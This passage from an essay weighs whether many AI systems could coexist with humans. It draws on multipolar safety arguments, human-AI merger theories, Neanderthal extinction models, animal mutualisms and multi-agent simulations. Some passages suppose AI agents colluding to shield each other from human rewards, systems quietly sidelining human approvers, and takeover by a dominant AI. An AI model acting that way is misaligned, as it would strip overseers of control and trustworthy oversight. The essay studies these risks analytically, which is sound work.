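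Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless think that many AIs would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If there is only one dominant AI, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them would share human values, and people could join a coalition with those AIs, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people might instead die as bystanders in wars between AIs.

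The calculation assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. If every company used the same flawed training method, nearly all the AIs might share the same fault, and a large population would be little safer than a single AI. The friendly tenth could also shrink over time if helping people put it at a disadvantage. However, if the first powerful AI has bad values but cannot take over, developers can learn from the mistake and correct it in later ones. Millidge considers this chance to try again a major advantage of a multipolar world.

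### Rivals that check each other

The novelist and astrophysicist David Brin proposes that AIs compete for rewards, such as electricity and memory space, by exposing each other's faults. He calls this reciprocal accountability in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection of short essays by Brin, Robin Hanson, Mike Godwin and others. People already use this approach to restrain people cleverer than themselves, for example by hiring one lawyer to oppose another.

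The method requires AI systems to have separate, lasting identities, because nobody can reward or punish an agent that can hide among its copies. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin calls for every AI agent to carry a unique digital licence. This would help meet two of Millidge's conditions, reputation and the punishment of cheats.

Separate licences would not guarantee that AI agents were really rivals. Two agents with different licences might be copies of the same model, with the same blind spots and perhaps the same goals. They might also find that they gain more by protecting each other than by collecting rewards from people. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) recognises that AI systems may find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. He also accepts that somebody has to make the rules, since unregulated competition soon breaks down.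 Opposing lawyers are useful because a judge neither side controls decides the case. If people are to be the judges, they must be able to understand the evidence and enforce the verdict, and both could become harder as AI improves.

Hanson, an economist, thinks people should see AI as a descendant rather than a rival. He argues that creatures compete with others that live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different and more powerful ones. He counts advanced AI as a descendant because it does not exist yet and will inherit much from human culture. This argument works best before advanced AI arrives, because once people and AI live at the same time and need the same land and energy, they also fit his description of rivals.

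### Merging instead of fighting

Hanson's view allows people to be replaced by their heirs, whereas a merger would make them part of whatever comes next. Biologists call the merging of separate organisms into a new kind of organism symbiogenesis. In the best-known example, two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed a partnership from which all animals and plants descend. The archaeon gave rise to the cell nucleus, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy.

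In September 2026 a working group met at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, to discuss whether the idea fits humans and AI. Google paid for part of the meeting, and one of the organisers was Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the critics of the Highlander assumption in *Noema*. He has presented a theory of symbiogenesis in which the merged whole can look like a singleton from outside and like many agents from inside. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* quotes another organiser, James Evans, as saying that AI might be more than a tool and "in some sense becomes part of us". The group plans a position paper and research on combined human-AI systems. So far it has offered a way of thinking about the question but no evidence that such a merger is happening.

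In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed more specifically that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection favours or rejects as a whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible division of labour in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people marry and what jobs they get, and in growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

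Reliance alone doesn't create a new individual. People cannot live without crops, but a farmer and a wheat field are still separate organisms. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains what else it would take. The combinations of humans and AI would have to differ from each other, produce new combinations and pass on their features. He describes three routes:

1. A permanent AI infrastructure shapes which people do well. This changes human evolution, but the combination as a whole does not reproduce.
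2. AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people that become too close to break.
3. Children inherit AI systems derived from those their parents used, so that each family passes on a human-AI pair.

Rainey considers inheritance within families the clearest route, because it needs only a reliable rule for passing AI systems on. But human generations last decades, while AI models become outdated within a few years. Most parents would probably want to give a child the newest model rather than a descendant of their own model, which would break the line of inheritance unless the family's data and settings carried over.

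Companies could change faster. Rainey imagines a firm that stores its routines, training and decision-making in an AI. The owners could copy that AI to a new place, where it would recruit people and build a firm much like the first. Competition would favour the combinations that copied themselves best, and they might select and keep the employees who complied with the AI.

Rainey warns that humans would not be in charge of the merged entity just because they created AI. Selection would act on the whole regardless of where its parts came from, so people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is calmer about such a change, pointing out that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms. But the complexity and stability of the resulting organisms don't show that the change was good for their parts. Unlike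 cells, people also have plans for their own lives that a merger could frustrate.

### Whether separate minds would last

AI systems could merge with each other much more easily than with people, since they can exchange internal data directly and developers can already combine the contents of two models. In an essay of September 2026, Millidge asks whether any separate minds would survive this. He starts with a simple model of selection. If S(π) is the competitive score of a kind of mind π, its share of the population is

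p(π) = e^(βS(π)) / Z

where β is the strength of selection and Z makes the shares add up to 1. If two kinds score 10 and 9, the better one is about 2.7 times as common when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as common when β is 10. As β grows without limit, only the kinds with the highest score remain. They may still differ in ways that don't affect the score, as two equally fast programs can use different names for their variables.

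The result changes if a kind's score depends on which others are present. A mixture of several kinds can then be stable, and stronger selection makes it more stable. But the mixture loses this stability if more intelligence always gives a higher score, whatever the others do. This requires that extra intelligence continue to take few resources and that a more intelligent mind be able to do everything its rivals can. Some advantages are hard to copy. For example, someone who imitates a president perfectly still isn't president. Millidge once expected specialised AI to become more important, but he now says that the success of large general systems has convincingly refuted this.

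A general "supermind" would not have to be uniform, because it could create or absorb specialists for every task, much as a human body contains liver cells and nerve cells. Millidge calls what is lost when a larger mind replaces an independent one with a part of itself the "internalisation gap". Independence has no competitive value if this gap is zero. The gap is larger if independent minds explore ideas that the supermind would never have tried, and some of them may then survive. Minds might also join for a single task and separate again, like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse.

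A merger could begin on fair terms. In his 2025 talk, Millidge suggested that a supermind that grew by persuading others to join would have to offer them something, so its values might reflect those of all its members. But the terms would probably depend on how much power each side brought, and a side that had given up its independence could not enforce them.

Millidge's test of real individuality is sovereignty. A mind is sovereign over some part of itself if a supermind could not change that part. People largely pass this test today because nobody can rewrite another person's brain, but AI models fail it because their developers can change them at will. Great distances would protect sovereignty in deep space but not in the solar system. Light takes only hours to reach the outer planets, and human empires held together even when messages took months.

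### Whether the absorbed side keeps a say

A merger might protect people better than a partnership would, even if people had no more say in it than mitochondria have in a cell. Separate partners can come to want different things, and one that always wants more will tend to overtake one content with enough. In a merger, people would be part of the whole, so harming them would also harm the whole.

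That protection lasts only while the human part is useful. Two merged systems might be identical except that one waits a day for people to approve each major decision, while the other decides in a second. The faster system will usually get ahead unless the people catch enough serious mistakes to make up for the delay. If they don't, systems that reduce human involvement will gradually displace those that keep it, even without any hostility toward people. A law requiring every system to include people would not solve the problem by itself. The system that complied with the least delay would have an advantage, and it might comply by keeping a human committee and ignoring its advice.

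People inside such systems would therefore need protection from a higher authority strong enough to punish any system that cut people out. Communities could try to build this from the bottom up. They would first learn to control the AI they already have, such as the algorithms that choose what people see online, and then use it to reach agreements with each other. Each community might have an AI steward that acted only in that community's interest. People would move to more powerful AI only once they could control the previous kind, and would stop if they found no safe way to continue.

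Limits on AI may be hard to maintain because AI with fewer limits may be more profitable, and each decision that people hand over can look harmless. Countries have sometimes banned profitable products. Under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out Freon and similar chemicals that damage the ozone layer before good substitutes were available on a large scale. The deadlines pushed companies to develop those substitutes. But Freon was worth far less to its makers than advanced AI could be to companies and armies. It is also easier to find a factory that makes a banned gas than to tell whether the people who sign a decision still have any influence over it.

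## Extinct humans and living animals: intelligent species side by side

Nobody has yet observed people and an independent artificial mind competing for resources, so the nearest evidence comes from other intelligent species that have lived alongside humans. For about 25 years, many anthropologists held a version of the Highlander assumption, until fossils from Kenya refuted it.

### Culture as a single niche

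In 1950 the ornithologist Ernst Mayr told a conference on Long Island that there had never been more than one human species at a time. Tattersall (2015), in *The Most Momentous Year in the History of Paleoanthropology*, describes how Mayr sorted every known human fossil into three species, each of which had evolved into the next. He argued that tools had broadened the niche of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) so much that the world had no room for a second species. He added that "man" was "particularly intolerant of competitors", and gave the end of the Neanderthals as an example.

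The anthropologist Milford Wolpoff, who believes he coined the name "single species hypothesis" in 1968, credits Mayr with first applying Gause's exclusion principle to hominins. Loring Brace developed the fullest version of the hypothesis, which Goodrum describes in *Charles Loring Brace IV (1930–2019)*. Brace argued that culture, meaning learned behaviour that one generation passes to the next, is the best way to exploit any niche. Two species with culture would therefore be in the same niche, and one would exclude the other. Populations in different regions would not split into new species either, because useful inventions and genes would keep spreading between them.

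Supporters extended this to the earliest hominins, who they thought already depended on tools for defence. The hypothesis predicted that no two hominin species would be found to have lived in the same place at the same time. When two fossils looked very different, Brace could reply that one was male and the other female, since the sexes differed more in early hominins than they do today.

If we replace "culture" with "general intelligence", this is very close to the claim that all intelligent agents occupy one niche. Both claims rest on the idea that a flexible enough mind can do anything, so it leaves no niche for any other.

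### Two kinds of footprint

In 1969 and 1975, Richard Leakey's team found two skulls near Lake Turkana in Kenya that were too different to be a male and female of the same species. One belonged to *Paranthropus boisei*, which had enormous chewing teeth and a brain of about 500 cubic centimetres. The other was an early *Homo erectus* with a much smaller face and a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres. In *Australopithecus, Homo erectus and the single species hypothesis*, Leakey and Walker (1976) presented the second skull as unequivocal evidence of *Homo erectus* from the same period as the first skull.

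Brace accepted that hominins had split into two species early on. He argued that exclusion had been weaker then, because culture was less developed, and that from *Homo erectus* onward there had still been only one lineage. This was a reasonable reply, but it made the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders could now say that any two species found together had too little culture to exclude each other.

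*Hominid paleoecology and competitive exclusion* (Winterhalder, 1981) made a more basic objection, that equating a niche with culture "has no analytic meaning". Ecologists describe a niche by what a species eats, where it lives and when it is active, whereas culture is a way of getting food. Two groups with excellent tools could use them to get different foods. Winterhalder expected that a hominin that met a competitor would first have moved to slightly different places, and perhaps become active at different times of day, then changed its diet over many generations.

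Footprints can show whether two species met. Fossil skulls cannot, because a single layer of rock may have built up over thousands of years. *Footprint evidence for locomotor diversity and shared habitats among early Pleistocene hominins* (Hatala, Roach and colleagues, 2024) describes a lakeshore at Koobi Fora, in the same part of Kenya, where hominins walked through mud about 1.5 million years ago. One crossed at a fairly brisk pace, and three others left single prints almost at right angles to the first track.

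When people today walk in mud, their prints become more arched the deeper they sink. Two of the single prints fit this pattern. The prints in the long track were much too flat for their depth, and the big toe pointed further outwards and varied more in angle from step to step. Hatala and colleagues compared them with 340 modern human prints and found no chance that five prints drawn from one person would be so unusual. They think *P. boisei* made the long track and *H. erectus* made the single prints. One species with extremely varied feet could also have made them all, but the skeletons support two species.

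Sediment covered the surface within hours or a few days, so the two species probably lived near each other at the same time. The same two ways of walking appear together at another site about 40 kilometres away, and the sites fall within a period of about 200,000 years.

That is long enough to be a serious test of exclusion. Suppose the two had shared a niche completely, and one had left 0.1 per cent more descendants in each 25-year generation. Over 200,000 years, or 8,000 generations, its numbers would have grown about 3,000-fold relative to the other's. Either the two were almost perfectly matched or, more plausibly, they were not complete competitors. Hatala and colleagues suggest that the two competed little because they ate different foods, though they present this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

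*P. boisei* died out before *H. erectus*, but the Koobi Fora evidence shows that two tool-age hominins could share a landscape for a long time. It is weaker evidence about two species that both depend on intelligence, since nobody knows how much *P. boisei* relied on tools.

### The last hundred thousand years

Brace's fallback claim, that only one human species has existed at a time since *Homo erectus*, has also proved wrong. At least five kinds of human were alive within the last 100,000 years: modern humans, Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia, and two small-bodied species, *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores and *Homo luzonensis* in the Philippines. The last known *H. erectus*, on Java, died slightly earlier. The number depends on how species are defined. Modern humans had children with both Neanderthals and Denisovans, so some researchers would count all three as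 one species.

Most of these populations lived far apart, two of them on islands. Their existence shows that several kinds of human could live on the planet at the same time, but not that they could share the same valley. By about 40,000 years ago, all or nearly all remaining humans were modern humans.

This is at most one case in support of the Highlander assumption. The other four disappeared while modern humans were spreading, so their losses are not four independent tests of what happens when intelligent species meet. Tattersall points out that nobody at Mayr's talk suggested that intolerance of competitors might be peculiar to *Homo sapiens*. If it is, the record is a warning about people but little evidence about other minds. An AI trained on human writing and built for commercial competition might or might not pick up the same intolerance.

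### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals are the best case for the idea that one intelligent species drives out another similar one. They hunted large animals, used fire and lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Researchers still disagree about why, and have mostly tested their explanations by building models and checking which ones reproduce the timing of the extinction.

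Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, made the strongest case for competition. He used a supercomputer to simulate Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moving across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. The two populations ate the same food, and a small fraction could interbreed. Timmermann then switched each process on and off. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not drive the overall extinction. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

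The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, therefore names competitive exclusion as the likely cause. The model does not specify the source of the advantage, which could have been better hunting, resistance to disease or a higher birth rate. The last two have little to do with intelligence.

Some field evidence is consistent with Neanderthals and modern humans competing for food. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) combined dates from archaeological sites with estimates of plant growth and the number of grazing animals. Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or just afterwards where the land was poor or unstable, while the two overlapped for longer where it was richer. Ecological theory would predict this if food was the limiting resource. But competition cannot explain the regions where Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans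 arrived, and small populations struggle on poor land even without competitors.

#### Replacement by chance

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that modern humans did not need any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In their model, Europe has a fixed number of territories, each with one band of hunter-gatherers. At each step, one band dies out and a copy of another takes its place, with both bands chosen at random regardless of species. Occasionally, a band of modern humans arrives from Africa.

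Suppose there are 100 territories, and each band of newcomers that gets established has a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually hold all of them. Usually the descendants die out. But if 500 such bands get established over time, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Modern humans could therefore fail many times and still replace the Neanderthals in Europe, and that replacement would be permanent.

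Kolodny and Feldman checked whether a takeover in their model would take a plausible amount of time, assuming Neanderthals and modern humans coexisted for about 12,000 years. With 5,000 people living in bands of 50, the data would rule out the model only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They also found that many simulated takeovers look like a steady advance, particularly near the end. A steady decline in Neanderthal sites is therefore weak evidence that modern humans were superior.

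Like the Highlander argument, this model assumes that both species occupy one niche, since territories are limited and each can hold only one band of either species. People sometimes cite it as an alternative to competition because it drops the premise that the better competitor wins. If two kinds of mind need all the same resources, one may end up alone even if neither is the better competitor, and the likely survivor is the one with a larger population elsewhere to draw on. Among AI systems that run on the same chips, this could favour the developer that can keep launching new copies over the one with the best model.

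#### Too few to last

Other explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction do not require modern humans. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so that the Neanderthals were in no way inferior, and simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 for up to 10,000 years.

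Inbreeding alone endangered only the groups of 50. The greater danger was the Allee effect, the tendency of some populations to reproduce more slowly when they are small, for instance because it is harder to find a mate or enough helpers. The share of women who have a child in a given year is

E = p × N/(N + A)

where N is the size of the population, p is the share when numbers are no obstacle, and A is the strength of the effect. Vaesen and colleagues set p at about a third, or one birth every three years. A population that began with 1,000 members always died out once A reached 301. Putting that value into the formula gives these intervals between births:

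| Population | Years between births |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 12.0 |

The decline is self-reinforcing because each loss delays the next birth. At the start, the four-year gap between births would have looked normal, since averages among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals, which weakens this account. Vaesen and colleagues looked for values that would cause extinction and argued that those values were plausible. Neanderthal populations had also been small for hundreds of thousands of years, so their size alone doesn't explain why Neanderthals disappeared when they did. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have contributed to the extinction without competing for food, by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from each other.

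Work from the last two years gives more support to contact between groups than to inbreeding as a factor in the Neanderthals' extinction. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* (2025) simulated individual people in a changing Europe. Changes in how many people the land could feed did not explain the extinction across the continent. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* made extinction more likely even when they had no advantage over Neanderthals, and links between groups were key to whether either species remained stable. This contradicts Timmermann's result that modern humans had to be considerably better at getting food, but both models simplify heavily, so the question remains open.

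Two genetic studies seem to conflict on the Neanderthals' condition before they died out. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 samples of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Nearly all late Neanderthals in Europe were unusually alike genetically because they descended from one group, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France, after the population had shrunk. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) examined both mitochondrial DNA and the rest of the genome, using remains of 27 individuals from Belgium and France. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and a well-preserved genome from Goyet in Belgium showed no sign of recent mating between close relatives.

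The two findings are compatible because mitochondrial DNA traces a single line of descent, which can narrow sharply while the rest of the genome keeps much of its variety. Together, the findings suggest that Neanderthals had come through one crisis and were not declining genetically when they met modern humans. That counts against the idea that their genes had already doomed them, but not against the Allee effect, which doesn't depend on harmful genes.

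#### Absorption

Neanderthals might also have merged into the newcomers. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) calculates that if small numbers of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal groups and having children there, modern human genes would have replaced almost all of the Neanderthal ones within 10,000 to 30,000 years, with no advantage on either side. In an invented example where newcomers supply 1 per cent of a group's genes in each generation, less than 2 per cent of the original genes remain after 400 generations, or 10,000 years (0.99⁴⁰⁰).

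If this happened, late Neanderthals should have modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestor for any of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years whose nuclear DNA has been recovered. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago and whose genomes have been sequenced had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

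Perhaps children of mixed couples usually grew up with modern humans. In that case Neanderthal groups would have lost members to their neighbours and gained none, which would have hurt a small population without diluting its ancestry. But mixing seems to have been uncommon. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, compared simulations with the genomes of 715 ancient Europeans, whose Neanderthal ancestry averaged about 2.1 per cent. The simulations that fit best had strong barriers to reproduction between the two populations.

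About 2 per cent of the DNA of people outside sub-Saharan Africa comes from Neanderthals, but no Neanderthal community survived, and nobody alive today represents their interests. This is a reason to doubt that a merger would save the weaker side.

#### What competition would look like

The philosophers Adrian Currie and Andra Meneganzin argue that demography should not count as a rival explanation to competition or climate. A population disappears when deaths and departures exceed births and arrivals, and hunger, cold and hostile neighbours can all cause this.

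In *Living on the edge*, a 2019 simulation of the Neanderthal population, a fall of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction within 2,000 years. A fall of 0.4 per cent took 10,000 years. A 10 per cent fall in adult survival, as from widespread violence, ended the population suddenly, but Neanderthals were spread too thinly for such violence to have reached them all. A competitor that took slightly more of the game each winter could have been enough to cause their extinction, without either side noticing.

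Much of this does not apply to people today. Estimates of the Neanderthal population run from 5,000 to 70,000, while there are more than eight billion people, so bad luck and difficulty finding mates do not threaten us. Timmermann's possibility still applies, because a competitor could get much better than us at using something that both sides need. A large population gives no protection against that if the resource stays scarce.

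### When more species make room for more

Mayr thought culture filled all the available niches. In 2024 the anthropologists Laura van Holstein and Robert Foley reported a pattern suggesting that culture can also create new ones. They estimated when each hominin species appeared and disappeared, allowing for gaps in the fossil record, and tested whether new species appeared more or less often when many others already existed.

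In most groups of vertebrates, new species appear more slowly as niches fill up. Van Holstein and Foley found the same pattern in earlier hominins, but in *Homo*, speciation was faster when more species already existed. They think technology may be the reason. A species that can make clothes, control fire or invent a new way of hunting can move into a new habitat without its body having to change first, and a population that settles there may evolve into a separate species.

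The finding rests on a small number of species, and experts disagree about how to separate them. It is also a correlation over hundreds of thousands of years across several continents, so it doesn't show that the species lived side by side. But the single species hypothesis predicts the opposite for the group that relied most on culture.

If inventive minds can open up new niches, why did intelligence like ours appear only once? A common answer is that such intelligence is extremely improbable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared late in the period during which Earth can support complex life. He explained this by proposing that intelligence required a few "hard steps", such as the origin of life or of complex cells, each of which would normally take much longer than the Sun's lifetime.

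If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the last one comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. With five steps and a period of 5.5 billion years, that leaves about 0.9 billion years after the last step. This is close to the roughly one billion years that Earth probably has left, which is why many people found the model convincing.

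In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright argued that an evolutionary step that happened only once need not have been hard. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage to take it may have shut out later ones. Once some bacteria could make oxygen from sunlight and water, for example, a second lineage just beginning to do so would have had to compete with bacteria that already did it well. Charles Darwin made a similar point about life itself in 1871, when he wrote that any new living matter would today be instantly eaten. Humans may also have appeared late because the atmosphere long had too little oxygen for large, active animals.

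If the first intelligent species prevents others from becoming intelligent, something like the Highlander assumption could be true. Mills and colleagues think this possibility should be tested, but nobody has shown that humans prevented another species from becoming intelligent. A species that is just starting to evolve an ability is also much easier to exclude than one that already has it. For example, bacteria that make oxygen badly may lose to those that make it well, but two lineages that both make it well can share an ocean, as plankton do.

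AI differs from such a beginner because people, who hold the niche, are paying for its development and protecting it from competition until it works. The argument applies better to relations among AI systems, since a company that already has a capable model can win the customers and buy the chips that a newcomer would need to catch up.

### Partners who find each other's food

Living animals offer clearer evidence than fossils because researchers can watch both species and run experiments. In parts of Africa, people looking for honey work with a small wild bird, the greater honeyguide. The bird knows where the bees' nests are and likes to eat wax, but it can't easily break into a nest or cope with the bees. People can do both with axes and smoke, but they are slow to find nests. The bird chatters at them and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The people open it, take the honey and usually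 leave some wax.

The biologist Claire Spottiswoode and two colleagues studied this partnership in the Niassa reserve in Mozambique, where Yao honey-hunters attract the birds with a loud trill followed by a grunt. When people followed a honeyguide, it led them to at least one nest about three-quarters of the time. In an experiment published in 2016, the team walked through the bush playing recordings of the call, other human sounds or another bird. The call raised the chance of being guided from 33 to 66 per cent, and the chance of finding a nest from 16 to 54 per cent.

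Honeyguides learn the signals local people use without being taught by people or by their parents, which lay their eggs in other species' nests. In 2023 Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood reported that honeyguides in northern Tanzania were more than three times as likely to respond to the whistle of the local Hadza people as to the Yao call. In Mozambique the birds preferred the Yao call. Two very different minds can therefore come to share a signal without a common language.

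In Brazil, fishers in the coastal city of Laguna work with wild bottlenose dolphins in much the same way. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the mullet, so they rely on the dolphins, which drive the fish towards the shore and make a sudden dive or other signal. The fishers then throw their nets, which break up the shoal and make individual fish easier for the dolphins to catch.

In a study published in 2023, Mauricio Cantor, Damien Farine and Fábio Daura-Jorge used drones, underwater sound recordings and years of records of individual dolphins to measure what fishers and dolphins each gained. Fishers were 17 times as likely to catch something when dolphins were present, and they caught nearly four times as many fish when they timed their throw to the dolphins' signal. Dolphins that fished with people had a 13 per cent higher survival rate, probably in part because they spent more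 time near the fishers and less in areas where illegal nets drown dolphins. The survival data are observational, so healthier dolphins may also have been more likely to join in.

The dolphins and fishers in Laguna want the same mullet, yet each catches more when the other is there, which makes them a particularly good counterexample to the idea that sharing a resource must lead to exclusion. But Gause's *P. caudatum* also did better with its competitor until food ran short. Mullet have been declining, and Cantor and colleagues warn that the partnership may not survive if there are too few fish to make it worthwhile.

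Even successful partners have conflicting interests. Wood and colleagues found in 2014 that honeyguides raised the rate at which the Hadza found bees' nests by 560 per cent. Yet the Hadza often buried, hid or burned the leftover wax, which is the birds' reward, because a hungry bird will go on guiding.

Both mutualisms also depend on each side having a skill that the other lacks. Where people have begun to buy sugar or keep bees in hives, they have stopped following honeyguides. The birds can survive this because they have other food, including wax from abandoned nests. People who depended on an AI economy for their income might have no comparable alternative. AI's need for human skills may also be temporary, since developers are trying to automate them.

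These two partnerships are also exceptions. Fishing gear kills an estimated 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises worldwide each year, mostly by accident. A dolphin's chances of survival depend much more on whether there are nets in the water than on its ability to cooperate with the people who set them.

### Great apes

Humans' closest living relatives have no skill that people need in the same way, and human expansion has been disastrous for them. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimate that Borneo lost nearly 150,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. The western chimpanzee population declined by about 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014. Surveys of Grauer's gorilla, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, suggested a fall from 16,900 in the mid-1990s to 3,800 in 2015, although a later, wider survey raised the current estimate to about 6,800.

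People cause these losses by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease. Only clearing resembles competition, since farmers and apes both use the land. On Borneo, the greatest number of orangutans disappeared from standing forests, which suggests that people killed many of them for meat or to protect crops. Female orangutans give birth about once every seven or eight years, so even a little killing can exceed births.

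Chimpanzees and gorillas share forests without one replacing the other, so they are not a clear case of one intelligent species excluding another. Over two decades in the Republic of Congo, Crickette Sanz and colleagues saw them feed in the same trees, and some individuals seemed to seek out particular members of the other species. But in Gabon in 2019, chimpanzees twice attacked groups of gorillas, and an infant gorilla died each time. The researchers who saw the attacks suspected competition for food. Still, the two species have lived together for a very long time, and neither can clear the forests they both live in.

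Humans differ in the scale of what they can take. A small overlap in needs was enough to endanger the apes once there were billions of people with chainsaws and guns, even though the apes had become no worse at living in forests. The competition equations predict this outcome when a rival's total demand grows very large.

Mountain gorillas are the exception. In the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, their number rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in the 2015–16 census. Rangers remove snares, vets treat injured animals in the wild, and tourists pay well to see them, which gives governments a reason to keep protecting them. These gorillas have passed the test of growing from rarity, but only because people decided to help them. All the world's mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest, totalling about 800 square kilometres and bordered by farmland.

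## Simulations: what artificial agents do when resources run short

Researchers can halve the food in a simulation, run it again and count the attacks, whereas they can't rerun the last 50,000 years with more game to see whether the Neanderthals survive. Because the simulated agents are artificial, they also resemble artificial minds in one way that Neanderthals and gorillas don't, although most of them are far simpler than an AI that could run an economy.

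### Apples and beams

In the best-known early experiment, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind put two agents in a small grid world called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). An agent earned a point for each apple it collected, and new apples grew after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other. Two hits removed the target for a while, which left all the apples to the attacker, but hits earned no points themselves. The agents learned from scratch by trial and error.

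The agents learned to collect apples peacefully when the apples grew back quickly, and to shoot each other more often when apples were scarce. Aiming takes time that an agent could spend collecting, so attacking helps it only when there are too few apples to keep both agents busy.

Larger neural networks made the agents better at whatever the rules rewarded. In the first game, agents with larger networks shot more often, probably because aiming is harder to learn than collecting. In a second game, Wolfpack, these agents cooperated more, because two hunters earned more if they were close together when one of them caught the prey.

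Two years later, Joseph Suarez and colleagues at OpenAI released Neural MMO, in which up to 128 agents searched a large map for food and water and could fight each other. Their only goal was to stay alive. Agents trained as a single population tended to explore along the same paths, but when the researchers trained eight populations together, the populations spread out into different parts of the map and avoided each other. They all still needed the same food and water, so they had separated only by place, which worked because the map had empty areas to move into.

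### Foragers and programs without plans

The outcome can depend heavily on the environment even with simpler agents. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) simulates two species that follow fixed rules and never learn. They search the same grid for the same food and differ only in how readily they breed. In an endless summer, ten fast breeders released among 100 slow ones drove the slow breeders to extinction in every run. This took about 650 generations on average in one pairing and 1,200 in another.

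Winters made coexistence possible. The slow breeders stored enough food to live through them, while the fast breeders died in large numbers and recovered quickly in spring. But both species could last only in a narrow range of conditions. If food grew back too well in winter, the fast breeders won, and if it grew back too slowly, both species died out. Even in the middle of this range, the outcome depended heavily on chance. With identical settings, some runs lost a species almost at once, while in one run both were still alive after a million generations. We can therefore infer little from a single history, such as that of the Neanderthals, about how likely its outcome was.

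The fast breeders could also benefit from their competitors. In one kind of winter, the fastest breeders always died out eventually if they had the grid to themselves, because they multiplied until nobody could store enough food. Slow breeders limited this growth by taking up some of the space.

Species in Stevenson's model cannot change their diet, but those in Koniakhin's (2019) *Effects of resource competition on evolution and adaptive radiation* can evolve new ones. When several resources were available in steady amounts, species quickly specialised, but in an unstable environment they did better by eating everything. Fluctuation can therefore protect a weaker competitor, as in Stevenson's model, or favour generalists, as in Koniakhin's. The second result is more worrying for people who hope AI systems will keep to a few specialised jobs.

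In the early 1990s, Thomas Ray started a system called Tierra with one hand-written program that copied itself, and he let the copies mutate. They competed for processor time and memory, and both parasites and symbiotic partners appeared among them, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters, none of which could copy itself. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two again. Although nothing rewarded copying, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of runs.

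The soup has a fixed number of places, so every new copy overwrites something else. This should favour a single winner, as the Highlander assumption predicts. When any string could meet any other, a successful copier usually filled at least half of the soup very quickly. When strings on a grid could meet only their neighbours, copiers spread more slowly, and several variants could coexist. In a version that used the instructions of a real processor from the 1970s, a few kinds of program shared the grid until others with a better copying method replaced them.

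Agüera y Arcas draws a hopeful lesson from such experiments. In a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he argued that mutation and selection explain only half of evolution, and that the creative half is merging, or symbiogenesis.

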